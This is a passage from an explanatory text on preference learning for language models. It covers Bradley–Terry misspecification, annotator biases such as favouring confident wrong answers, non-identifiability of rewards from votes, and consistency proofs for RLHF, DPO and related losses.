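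Passing the test is also limited evidence. If annotators consistently favour long answers, they add a bonus to every long answer's score, and the test does not detect this bias.

Knowing how a dataset was built can also reveal problems before anyone collects extra votes. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that Bradley–Terry holds automatically if the chosen and rejected answers to each prompt come independently from two separate sources, such as a strong model and a weak one. An answer's score is then the logarithm of how many times more often the strong model writes it than the weak one does. If the strong model writes an answer 30% of the time and the weak one 10%, the score is $\log 3$. Such data may contain no human judgment, so a perfect fit wouldn't show that Bradley–Terry describes people. Datasets in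 which someone made the chosen answer by editing the rejected one break the independence condition, and Pukdee and colleagues suggest treating them with suspicion.

### What the fit converges to when the model is wrong

Developers can fit Bradley–Terry whether or not their data pass the test, and training will still settle on some scores. Pukdee and colleagues work out which ones. Let $p(y,y')$ be the observed probability that people prefer $y$ to $y'$. Up to a constant and a positive scaling factor, the Bradley–Terry loss equals

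$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,\{y,y'\})}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y,y')\,\big\|\,\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))\big)\Big]$$

where the KL divergence is between the observed and fitted chances of each outcome, and pairs count in proportion to how often people compare them. Minimising the loss therefore projects the observed preferences onto the nearest set that some scores can represent. If the preferences are already representable, the fit recovers them exactly. Otherwise it gets as close as it can, and gets closest on the pairs that the developer chose to collect most often.

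They checked this on artificial data with 16 items, using one set of preferences that followed Bradley–Terry and another that didn't but had the same projection. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the fitted scores approached that projection in both cases. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the first set, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 for the second, because the projection did not describe those preferences well.

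Besides introducing an average error of a few points, the projection can change which answer comes first. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. Annotators easily notice the difference between B and C, but struggle to see what makes A better than either. For instance, A might be a careful, dense explanation, and B and C short ones, with C plainly worse than B. At one of the scales Xing considers, annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60%, and B to C 88%, so the majority is right about every pair.

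With unlimited votes, split equally among the pairs, and C's score set to zero, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives A a score of about 0.98 and B about 1.11. It therefore ranks the second-best answer first. A beats B in their direct comparison, but B beats C by a large margin and A beats C only narrowly, which is enough to put B ahead overall.

| Comparison | Annotators | Fit with equal votes per pair | Fit with twice as many A–B votes |
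|---|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 60% | 47% | 52% |
| A preferred to C | 60% | 73% | 75% |
| B preferred to C | 88% | 75% | 73% |

The last column comes from the same annotators with the same opinions. The only change is that they compare A with B twice as often as either of the other pairs, and this puts A first. A developer who reports a reward model's ranking therefore also needs to report how the pairs were sampled.

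Policy training can make the mistake larger. If the reference policy writes A and B equally often and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy for the equal-votes scores writes B about 3.4 times as often as A. A general preference model would do better here, because A beats both of the others and the Nash equilibrium without a penalty is therefore to write A every time.

### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Xing looked for the same kind of misfit in 57,477 real votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two language models. The votes covered 64 models. Xing removed ties, which made up 31% of the votes, and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. The largest group of models linked by these pairs had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. It contains 43 independent loops on which the log-odds could fail to sum to zero.

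The test measures the cyclic share, which is the share of the variation in the log-odds that no set of scores can represent. Xing finds the scores that best fit the 74 log-odds, giving more weight to pairs with more votes, and then divides the sum of the squared residuals by the sum of the squared log-odds. The cyclic share was 4.2%.

Some of this was bound to be chance, because a pair with 100 votes gives only a rough estimate of its log-odds. To find out how much, Xing fitted Bradley–Terry to the votes and used it to simulate the whole dataset 2,000 times. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% across the simulations and stayed below 3.5% in 95% of them. If voters followed Bradley–Terry, a share as large as the real one would arise less than 1% of the time ($p = 0.008$), so no single score per model fits these votes.

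The misfit is small, however. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits per comparison relative to the observed vote shares, or about 0.0013 bits after a correction for sampling noise, while an evenly split vote carries one bit. For two closely matched models, 0.0013 bits corresponds to an error of about two percentage points in the predicted vote share. An error this small is acceptable for most purposes of a leaderboard, although it might change the order of models with nearly equal scores. The cyclic share on Chatbot Arena is also less than a seventh of the share in the three-answer example, which is about 31%.

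The result is also somewhat sensitive to how Xing handled the data. It remained significant when the minimum number of votes per pair was 50 ($p = 0.046$) or 200 ($p = 0.008$). Counting each tie as half a win for both models weakened it to $p = 0.06$, and it lost significance when Xing also included pairs with few votes.

It is much less clear why the cycles exist. Xing attributes them to voters noticing some differences more easily than others, and the breakdown by topic offers a little support. The cyclic share was largest for coding prompts, at 8.1% against 4.5% expected from noise, but this difference could easily be chance ($p = 0.088$). Mathematical prompts showed no excess, which counts against the explanation because long proofs, like code, are hard to check. The data for each topic were too sparse to settle the matter.

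Pooling could produce the same pattern. The votes combine many people and prompts, and the platform decided which models to compare. Suppose one model writes excellent code but mediocre poems. If it is compared with one rival mostly on code and with another mostly on poems, the pooled votes can form a cycle even if every voter uses the same scores and pays full attention.

The study also differs from RLHF because it tests whether each *model* can have a single score across all prompts, whereas a reward model scores each answer to a prompt separately. The reward model's scores could fit better than the leaderboard's because they don't have to average over code and poems, or they could fit worse because subtle differences between two answers may be harder to notice. To find out, developers would need many votes on every pair among a few answers to the same prompt, and a record of who cast each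 vote so that they could look for disagreement between groups.

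## What feedback data cannot reveal, however much is collected

Annotators can pass the cycle test and still put the wrong answer first. Suppose someone asks the medical assistant whether ibuprofen is safe with their blood pressure tablets. One answer correctly explains that it depends on the tablets and on the person's kidneys, and suggests asking a pharmacist. Another states confidently that ibuprofen is safe with all of them. By the company's written standard, the careful answer is worth 1 more. Annotators partly notice this, but they also like confidence, which adds 1.5 to the wrong answer's score. The log-odds that an annotator picks the correct answer are then

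$$1 - 1.5 = -0.5, \qquad \sigma(-0.5) \approx 0.38$$

so the correct answer wins only 38% of comparisons. A third answer, hesitant and also wrong, shows why the cycle test doesn't help.

| Answer | True value | Bonus for confidence | Score behind the annotators' choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and correct | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Confident and wrong | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Hesitant and wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

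The log-odds around the loop from careful to confident to hesitant and back sum to zero (−0.5 + 1.5 − 1 = 0), so Bradley–Terry fits these annotators perfectly. As the amount of data grows, a consistent estimator will converge to the model's true scores, shown in the last column, which rank the confident wrong answer first.

Collecting more votes makes the mistake look more certain. A majority of 11 annotators picks the wrong answer over the correct one about 80% of the time, and a majority of 101 does so more than 99% of the time. If the reference policy produces both answers equally often and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy produces the wrong answer about 148 times as often as the correct one. The wrong answer would also have the higher win rate if the same annotators judged it.

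The figures 1 and 1.5 are hypothetical, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists preferring fluent wrong answers as a common error in preference data. Xing proves that fixed bonuses like these reverse the ranking of a pair whenever the difference in bonuses is larger than the difference in value that annotators notice.

### Many rewards fit the same votes

Xing writes the log-odds for a pair of answers as

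$$\ell = b + k\,\Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference in value that annotators would see if they took everything relevant into account. As before, their attention $k$ is how much of that difference they notice. The default $b$ covers every other influence, such as a preference for confident answers or for whichever answer comes first. We can learn only $\ell$ from votes, not $\Delta$, $k$ or $b$ separately.

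Xing's non-identification result follows almost immediately. Give the answers any values at all and choose any attention that isn't negative. Then set $b = \ell - k\Delta$ for each pair, and the formula reproduces every vote share exactly. All four rows below predict that the careful answer wins 38% of the time:

| Real advantage of the careful answer, $\Delta$ | Attention, $k$ | Default, $b$ |
|---|---|---|
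| 1 | 1 | −1.5 |
| 15 | 0.1 | −2 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0 |

A developer can't establish that the confident answer is better by assuming that annotators have no defaults, because that assumption picks the bottom row of the table, where the confident answer is better. Even under this assumption, the votes would show which answer in each pair is better, but not by how much. Log-odds of 0.5 could come from a gap of 0.5 at full attention or a gap of 5 at a tenth of full attention.

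A larger reward model doesn't help, since all the explanations fit the votes equally well. Starting with a probability for each explanation and updating on the votes doesn't help either, because if two explanations predict the same votes, no vote can change the odds between them. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post, makes this point about physics, where it is harmless because people can use either of two theories that always make the same predictions. Here the choice of explanation matters, because an assistant trained on one row of the table will recommend the pharmacist and an assistant trained on another will tell people that ibuprofen is safe.

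Watching what people do over a long period has the same problem. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who repeatedly chooses among several options and learns from the results. Suppose one option works half the time, but the user mistakes 40% of its failures for successes, so it seems to work 70% of the time. The paper proves that this user and an unbiased user whose option really does work 70% of the time produce identical patterns of choices over any length of time, provided they start with the same beliefs and choose by the same rule. An observer who sees only the choices, and doesn't know how often the options work, can tell which user is biased no better than chance.

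### Close comparisons and hidden ones

Suppose 100 annotators compare two answers about fever medicine for a toddler and split 50–50. The answers might differ only in wording, or one might recommend ten times the safe dose and nobody checked the arithmetic. Xing describes the first kind of comparison as hard because the answers are close, and the second as hard because the difference is hidden. Bradley–Terry gives the two answers equal scores in both cases, so in the second case the optimal policy will recommend the overdose just as often, relative to the other answer, as the reference policy did.

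Hidden differences can also waste a labelling budget. Under Bradley–Terry, a vote is most informative about the gap between two answers' scores when the split is close to even, so a developer might sensibly collect more votes on such pairs. But votes also split about evenly when annotators can't see the difference at all, and then each extra vote is random and carries no information about which answer is better.

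Xing calculates how many votes a developer needs at a minimum. To decide which of two answers is better with an error rate of at most $\alpha$, when the real gap is $\Delta$, the number of independent labels $n$ must satisfy

$$n \ge \frac{4(1-2\alpha)^2}{k^2\Delta^2}$$

With 5% error and a gap of 1, the right-hand side is $3.24/k^2$, which means at least 4 labels at attention 1 and at least 324 at attention 0.1. In practice the numbers are larger. A simple majority vote would need 11 labels at attention 1 and about 1,080 at attention 0.1.

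Attention enters the formula squared, so doubling it helps as much as quadrupling the number of labels. A company should therefore be willing to pay up to four times as much per label for a procedure that doubles attention. Choosing the pairs more cleverly does not make up for annotators examining them superficially.

The formula assumes that the developer knows $k$ and that there is no default. With the ibuprofen answers, the default is larger than the difference annotators notice, so the majority is wrong and no number of labels is enough.

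### Why the simplest explanation doesn't settle it

When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this rule isn't enough for a developer to infer people's preferences from their choices, even if the learner already knows what a person would do in every situation.

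"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" splits a person into a reward function $R$, which describes what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The learner observes only the resulting behaviour, $p(R)$. Any reward function is compatible with that behaviour, because the planner could produce it whatever the reward. Without some assumption about the planner, a system that tries to serve the person can't guarantee low regret either. Whatever it does, some possible reward function makes its regret at least half as large as the worst regret any system could have.

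To measure simplicity, Armstrong and Mindermann use the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Three absurd explanations turn out to be very simple:

- The person wants nothing, and their planner just produces the behaviour.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and is perfectly rational.
- The person wants to avoid doing what they do, and always picks the worst option.

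The proof compares program lengths. Any program that describes a planner and a reward becomes a program for the behaviour once you add a short instruction to apply one to the other. A few more lines turn a program for the behaviour into a program for any of the three absurd explanations. So the shortest program for each absurd explanation is at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any explanation. The proof depends on a programming language in which these additions are short, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable.

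They also show that simplicity can't be used to distinguish a reward from its opposite. If you reverse the reward in any explanation that fits the behaviour, and also reverse the planner so that it treats every reward as its negative, the two changes cancel. The behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer. A patient who wants to recover and plans sensibly is therefore about as simple to describe as one who wants to stay ill but plans to get the opposite of what they want.

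Their remaining claim, that the explanation most people would accept is much more complex than the absurd ones, is only a conjecture. In support, they point out that human biases are intricate. For instance, an irrelevant number can affect what people will pay, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that cultures disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple method for separating wants from biases.

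These arguments aren't very convincing. The behaviour also contains the detail about chocolate and wine, so any program that generates the behaviour has to account for that detail, and the sensible explanation might be the shortest way to do so. A similar argument would imply that we can't discover the laws of physics, because someone could always describe the whole history of the universe as a starting condition and add laws that do nothing. But the result about opposites doesn't depend on the conjecture, because even if the sensible explanation is the simplest, its reverse is almost as simple.

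The weak assumption that people don't systematically choose what they least want would rule out the reverse, but a learner can't get this assumption from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and argue that people must already share some of them, because people often agree about when someone else is being irrational. In the ibuprofen case, the company's statement of intended behaviour provides one. The intended behaviour includes honesty about uncertainty, so a liking for unjustified confidence belongs in the default and not in the reward.

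### When the assumed human model is slightly wrong

No assumption about how people choose will be exactly right. Whether this matters depends on how much a small error in the assumption changes the inferred reward. Most of the theory concerns demonstrations, where a learner infers a reward from a person's actions, so applying it to comparisons takes some care.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) starts with a worst case for tasks with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any dataset and any assumed human model, it constructs a person who matches the model as closely as you like in every situation, but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. The squared error in the reward's parameters is more than half the largest possible. The construction changes the person's behaviour only in tiny intervals around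 the exact actions in the dataset. A real bias is unlikely to line up with the dataset like this, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan don't expect the case to arise much in practice.

Their more hopeful result rules out such abrupt changes. If $\theta^*$ stands for the true reward's parameters and $\tilde\theta$ for the inferred ones, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\text{true behaviour}\,\|\,\text{assumed behaviour}\big)\Big]$$

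where the average on the right runs over the situations $s$ that the person encounters, and both behaviours are for the true reward. Halving the error in the human model halves the bound. The constant $c$ comes from the main condition, strong log-concavity, which limits how the probability of an action can change with the reward. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make them switch to vanilla. This sounds harmless, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates it.

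The experiments were consistent with the hopeful result. In simulations of people who underestimated how often a move would go wrong, or who cared too much about immediate rewards, small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred reward. The experiments also used demonstrations from 10 people playing the game Lunar Lander, who often crashed because they misjudged gravity. The inferred reward steadily improved as the assumed model changed from a near-perfect player to one that imitated these people more closely.

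But a developer can't use the bound to certify a reward, because it compares true and assumed behaviour at the true reward, which the developer doesn't know. In the ibuprofen example, given the true reward, Bradley–Terry without a default would predict that 73% of annotators choose the correct answer, while only 38% do. Nobody could detect this large modelling error from the votes alone. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data would identify a unique reward if the human model were right, which sets aside the problem Xing describes. They warn that relying on the bound when its conditions fail could produce a catastrophically wrong reward without anyone knowing.

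*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) shows exactly which mistaken assumptions about people are harmless. If a learner assumes that people are noisily rational, the reward it infers will have the right optimal policies as long as, in every situation, the real person takes the best action most often and every other action at least occasionally. The reward will rank *all* policies correctly only if the person really is noisily rational, though the learner may have the wrong value for the rationality parameter $k$. If the learner instead assumes perfect rationality, no kind of error is safe.

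The requirement that the best option be the most popular one is a useful check, and the ibuprofen answers fail it. But when the feedback consists of comparisons, passing the check doesn't guarantee that the fitted model will rank the best option first. In Xing's earlier example with three answers, the majority was right about every pair, and the Bradley–Terry fit still ranked the second-best answer first. This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate, who consider only behaviour that the assumed model could have produced, and no set of Bradley–Terry scores produces a cycle.

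*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion than Hong and colleagues. It measures the distance between two rewards by how differently they rank policies, on a scale from 0 to 1. If small changes in reward always cause small changes in behaviour, an arbitrarily small error about behaviour can lead to an error close to 1 in the inferred reward.

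The two results differ mainly because they measure error differently. Suppose one person values tea at 0.001 and coffee at 0, and another has the values the other way round. They behave almost identically, and the squared distance between their rewards, which Hong and colleagues use in their bound, is only 0.000002. But they rank the drinks in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which few people may have. But low attention produces the same pattern in preference data, because it pulls all the log-odds towards zero even when a lot is at stake.

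The analysis also covers people who act over several steps. If the learner is even slightly wrong about how much the person discounts later rewards, it can't guarantee an error below 0.5. This could matter for an agent that learns from watching people work, but the problem doesn't arise when a person compares two finished answers.

A learner can also be wrong about which options a person noticed. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't see the cheaper, larger pack beside it. A robot that assumes they saw both concludes that they like flashy packaging and want fewer peanuts. In simulations, such mistakes were often harmless. They did the most damage when the robot wrongly assumed that the person had considered the best option, and in the extreme case the robot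 learned the opposite of the true reward. Comparisons can have the same problem even though both answers are on the screen, because an annotator who reads only the opening paragraphs hasn't really considered a warning near the end.

### What would add information

The company can measure a bias directly by using questions with known answers. It could show annotators two equally correct answers, one more confident than the other. In the ibuprofen example, they would choose the confident one 82% of the time, a log-odds of 1.5. About 640 independent votes would estimate the log-odds to within 0.2, with 95% confidence. The company could also show them a correct and an incorrect answer in the same tone. They would choose the correct one 73% of the time, a log-odds of 1. Subtracting 1.5 from the scores of confident answers would then put the correct answer first.

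This correction assumes that annotators favor confidence just as much on questions where the company doesn't know the answer. They may well favor it more there, because those questions tend to be harder to check. The experiment also can't establish that the 1.5 is a bias. It measures how much confidence affects votes, and whether to subtract that effect depends on the company's statement.

Expert checks help if experts notice what other annotators miss. If experts liked confidence just as much, the correct answer would start to win once attention rose above 1.5. But experts have preferences too. A doctor might favour answers that sound like a doctor, so it is better to ask experts whether particular claims are true than which answer they prefer. To counter confidence bias, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends fact-checking, expert labels and retrieval grounding (basing answers on documents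 that someone can look up). The company can check a sample, but it should draw that sample from all its comparisons, not only the close ones, because a popular error can win by a large margin.

More time may also make annotators more attentive. To test this, the company could have annotators compare the same pairs, giving some one minute and others ten. If an even split becomes 80–20 with more time, the annotators with one minute probably missed a difference between the answers. If it stays even, the answers may be close, or ten minutes may still be too short. Xing recommends experiments that vary time, access to information and help from AI, but hasn't run them on preference data.

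Response times are easier to collect, because labelling platforms usually record them already. Xing examined them in the tilted-bar experiment, where the true gap was known. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about the gap's size and direction together, but only 0.0001 bits about its size alone. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. This is modest evidence for using response times with language models, since judging an angle is very different from judging medical advice. Someone who overlooks a wrong dose may also answer quickly, which would make the comparison look easy.

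Another option is to change $k$ for comparisons that look biased. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) uses a language model to look for signs of bias, and finds that reward learning improves even when the detection is imperfect. Lowering $k$ limits the damage from a suspect comparison by giving it less influence, but it doesn't show which answer is better. The extra information comes from the language model, so the model's judgments need their own justification. The paper warns of paternalism when a model's judgment of what is true overrides what people explicitly said.

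A developer can also intervene and see how people respond. Biechy and colleagues show that this can expose confirmation bias, in which people discount evidence against what they already believe. The developer makes an option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, while a user with a strong enough bias explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. The proof requires a user who is already nearly certain that the option works, and the method can fail for biases that don't depend on beliefs. A medical company could try this with its annotators by planting a series of plainly wrong answers from one labelled source among their tasks and checking whether they keep choosing that source. It can't do the same with patients, because that would mean giving them bad advice.

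## Proving that the loss has the right minimiser

Even if the company has fixed its labels, so that annotators notice what matters and no longer favour unjustified confidence, it still has to show that lowering the loss moves the model towards something worth having. Researchers usually do this with a consistency proof. A loss is consistent for a target if minimising it on unlimited data yields that target. A claim of consistency must therefore name the target, and methods with very similar losses can have very different targets.

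### Why the logistic loss is consistent

Take the earlier question about antibiotics for a cold, with one answer that correctly explains that they don't work and another that names one. Suppose 73% of annotators choose the correct answer, and let $u$ be the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the wrong one. The average logistic loss, which reward models and DPO both use, is then

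$$0.73\,\log(1+e^{-u}) + 0.27\,\log(1+e^{u})$$

As $u$ grows, the first term falls and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\sigma(u) = 0.73$, so $u$ is about 1, and because the curve is convex, this is the only minimum. The same argument works for any share $\eta$ strictly between 0 and 1, and the minimiser is the log-odds, $\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$. If the model can set $u$ separately for every pair, minimising the average loss recovers the annotators' log-odds for each pair. Wills and colleagues write out this proof for preference data but don't claim it as new, since statisticians proved the same result for the logistic loss long before DPO existed.

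Other losses recover less information about annotators' choices. The hinge loss is $\max(0, 1-u)$ for each vote for the first answer and $\max(0, 1+u)$ for each vote for the second. Its average over the votes is lowest at $u = 1$ whether 51% or 99% of annotators choose the first answer, so it is consistent for the majority's choice but not for the size of the majority.

"Unlimited data" here means unlimited votes on every pair, and real datasets have far fewer. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that annotators typically compare each answer with just one other, once, whereas the average model on Chatbot Arena had been compared more than 26,000 times. A reward model therefore has to estimate the odds for one pair from votes on similar pairs, and the proof above doesn't show that it will do this well.

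### What a small loss guarantees

Training never quite reaches the minimum, so a developer also needs to know how good a model is when its loss is close to the minimum. A calibration inequality shows that if the excess loss is small, the shortfall in something people care about more directly is also small.

The inequality that Wills and colleagues use concerns preference agreement, or in their terms contextual preference accuracy. A DPO policy agrees with an annotator about a pair if training has raised the probability of the annotator's choice relative to the other answer. The best possible agreement, $P^*$, comes from siding with the majority on every pair. If $P$ is the policy's agreement, $\mathcal{L}$ its loss and $\mathcal{L}^*$ the lowest loss that any predictor could achieve, then

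$$P^* - P \;\le\; \sqrt{2\,(\mathcal{L}-\mathcal{L}^*)}$$

An excess loss of 0.02 therefore keeps agreement within $\sqrt{0.04} = 0.2$, or 20 percentage points, of the best possible.

The proof starts with a single pair of answers. If a share $\eta$ of annotators prefer the first answer and the model predicts $q$, the excess loss is the KL divergence between these two probabilities. Pinsker's inequality bounds $|\eta - q|$ by $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. The model loses agreement only if $q$ is on the opposite side of 50% from $\eta$, and then it loses $|2\eta - 1|$, which is at most $2|\eta - q|$. The loss in agreement on one pair is therefore at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. The same bound holds for averages over pairs because the average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average.

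The guarantee is weak unless the excess loss is very small. If annotators split 70–30 on every pair, the best possible agreement is 70%, and an excess loss of 0.02 guarantees only 50%, the same as a coin toss. To guarantee agreement within 5 points of the best, the excess loss must be at most 0.00125. The policy may do much better than the bound, but the developer can't tell from the training curve, which shows $\mathcal{L}$ but not $\mathcal{L}^*$. Estimating $\mathcal{L}^*$ would require repeated votes on the same pairs.

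Wills and colleagues stress that even perfect agreement doesn't establish that the model gives better answers. Suppose the reference policy gives the correct antibiotic answer 10% of the time and the wrong one 20%, and training changes these to 8% and 10%. The ratio of correct to wrong has risen from 0.5 to 0.8, so the policy agrees with the majority. But the correct answer has become rarer and is still less common than the wrong one. The other 82% of the time, the model gives answers that nobody compared.

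### Consistent for what?

To see how much the choice of target matters, suppose instead that the reference policy gives only these two answers, the wrong one 90% of the time. As before, 73% of annotators choose the correct answer, which under Bradley–Terry is a reward gap of 1. Four kinds of method could each be consistent here and lead to different policies:

| Target | How often the target policy gives the correct answer |
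|---|---|
| KL-penalised optimum with $\beta = 1$ (RLHF and DPO) | 23% |
| Distribution of preferred answers (density-ratio methods) | 14% |
| Correct ordering of the answers | Not specified |
| Language model inferred from preferences, with $\gamma = 1$ | 73% |

The first figure follows from the earlier check of this pair, in which the optimal policy gave the wrong answer about 3.3 times as often as the correct one. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, write this optimum directly in terms of votes:

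$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi^*(y_l)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\left(\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) objects that proofs of convergence to this policy are tautologies, because they show that training on the RLHF objective approaches its optimum but give no reason to want that optimum. This objection is fair even when the proofs are correct. The paper adds that the penalty creates a dilemma as data accumulate. If $\beta$ shrinks to zero, the policy eventually gives only its top-scoring answer, and if $\beta$ stays above zero, the reference policy keeps pulling the model away from what it has learned.

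Density-ratio methods don't assume Bradley–Terry. They learn from one set of preferred answers and one set of rejected answers, and aim to make the model write like the first set. Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, call this target the "true human preference", by which they mean the distribution of preferred answers as an annotator defines it. If an annotator has to pick between two answers drawn at random from the reference policy, both answers are wrong in 81% of cases. Including the mixed pairs, the annotator picks the wrong answer 86% of the time. A method that is consistent for the distribution of preferred answers will learn to give the wrong answer just as often, so assuming less about the annotators hasn't produced a better target.

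These methods also assume that the same share of the reference policy's answers is good for every prompt. An assistant that handles most heartburn questions well and most drug interactions badly would violate this assumption. The proof also may not cover the loss that developers use in practice. An earlier density-ratio method, DDRO, was consistent in its original form, but its gradients exploded during training. Its developers transformed the loss to stabilise it, and Takahashi and colleagues point out that the consistency proof doesn't apply to the transformed version. Their own method uses a bounded ratio, so they can train on the loss they analysed.

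Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, because its job is to identify the good ones, and they show that an ordinary classifier can do this as well as Bradley–Terry can. A proof about ordering is enough if the assistant writes ten answers and shows the user the one with the highest score, but not if the developer uses RLHF's KL-penalised objective, where the gaps between scores also matter. Scores of 1 and 0 give the same order as scores of 10 and 0, but with $\beta = 1$ the first pair leads to the correct answer 23% of the time and the second leads to it more than 99.9% of the time.

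*Beyond RLHF* has its own proposal, which is to imagine an ideal language model $\pi^*$ and assume that its probabilities determine how annotators vote:

$$\text{odds that } y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \;=\; \left(\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}\right)^{\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 1$, a 73–27 vote means the ideal model gives the correct answer 73% of the time. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the figure is 88%. Like $\beta$, $\gamma$ is chosen by the developer. The advantage of this approach is that the target doesn't depend on the reference policy, however bad that policy is. But it's unclear why annotators' votes should track an ideal model's probabilities. There are thousands of ways to word a careful explanation about colds, and a good model might use each of them very rarely, so the probability of one exact text is a poor guide to its quality. The paper's reply is that existing methods already make similar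 assumptions without stating them, which is a good reason to state the assumption but doesn't justify it.

None of these targets is the intended behaviour. The company's statement requires the assistant to tell people what is true, which means giving the correct answer every time. The consistency proof doesn't compare that requirement with the target's actual probabilities, so the company has to do so separately.

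### When the model cannot represent the minimiser

So far we have assumed that the model can set the score for every pair independently. In a real network, changing a parameter to make one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of others. Gopalan and colleagues construct a small example in which this dependence makes DPO harmful, even with unlimited votes from annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

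There are three answers: a middling one with reward 2, the best one with reward 3 and the worst one with reward 1. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives these answers with probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, respectively. At the start $\theta$ is 0, so the answers are equally likely and the average reward is 2. Raising $\theta$ makes the middling answer more likely and the best one less likely, and lowering it does the opposite.

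Now suppose that almost all the comparisons are between the middling answer and the worst one. DPO's score difference for this pair is $\beta\theta$, the true gap in reward is 1, and so the loss is lowest at $\theta = 1/\beta$. DPO has learned the right thing about the pair it saw. But $\theta$ is now positive, so the best answer has become rarer. Gopalan and colleagues prove the result for large $\beta$, where the changes are small. With $\beta = 1$ they are easier to see:

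| Policy | Middling answer (reward 2) | Best answer (reward 3) | Worst answer (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, mostly middling–worst comparisons | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| DPO, mostly middling–best comparisons | 19% | 51% | 31% | 2.20 |
| RLHF with the true rewards | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |

The two DPO policies come from annotators with identical opinions, and differ only in which pairs the developer collected. RLHF can't lower the average reward in this way if its reward model is accurate. The reference policy incurs no penalty, so any policy that scores higher on the RLHF objective must earn more reward. The consistency proof for DPO is still correct, but the minimiser it describes is a policy that this model can't represent. Training instead produces the representable policy that best fits the collected comparisons, which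 can be worse than the reference policy.

One parameter for three answers is an extreme case, and it is less clear how much such restrictions harm real language models. Gopalan and colleagues modified DPO by adding an adjustable number for each answer in the training data, to absorb the part of the reward that the policy can't express. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general preference data and tested it on exam questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after the modified method. The large difference between the two methods fits their explanation, though the extra numbers might also help for other reasons.

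*Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) makes a broader claim, that for neural networks no standard preference loss gives a useful guarantee about ranking. The proof relies on two answers so similar that every network in the class gives them almost the same score. Suppose the scores can differ by at most 0.01, and all annotators prefer the first answer. The best network has a loss of about 0.688, while a network that ranks the pair the wrong way round, by the same 0.01, has a loss of about 0.698. Choosing even more similar answers can make this difference in loss as small as you like.

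This result is compatible with the inequality that Wills and colleagues use, because the two measure excess loss differently. Mohri and Zhong compare a network with the best network in its class, while Wills and colleagues compare it with the best predictor of any kind, which would have a loss of zero here. By that second standard both networks do badly, so the inequality guarantees nothing about either. A loss that has stopped falling therefore isn't necessarily a good one. A model that predicts 50–50 for every pair gets a loss of 0.69, so a developer should be suspicious of any loss near that when annotators mostly agree.

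The claim about neural networks is also too general. The theorem applies only if, for any tolerance, there is some pair of answers whose scores no network in the class can separate by more than that tolerance. Mohri and Zhong call this condition equicontinuity and acknowledge that their definition isn't the standard one. They also assume that some network in the class ranks each pair correctly. But if developers can multiply that network's scores by any number, they can separate the pair by any amount, and the condition fails. The negative result therefore covers networks whose scores can't change quickly between similar answers, provided that some pairs of answers are arbitrarily similar.

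Mohri and Zhong use this kind of scaling in a positive result. If there are finitely many pairs, the annotators never disagree, and the network can rank every pair correctly, then driving the DPO loss to zero also eliminates ranking errors. In real preference data, however, annotators do disagree.

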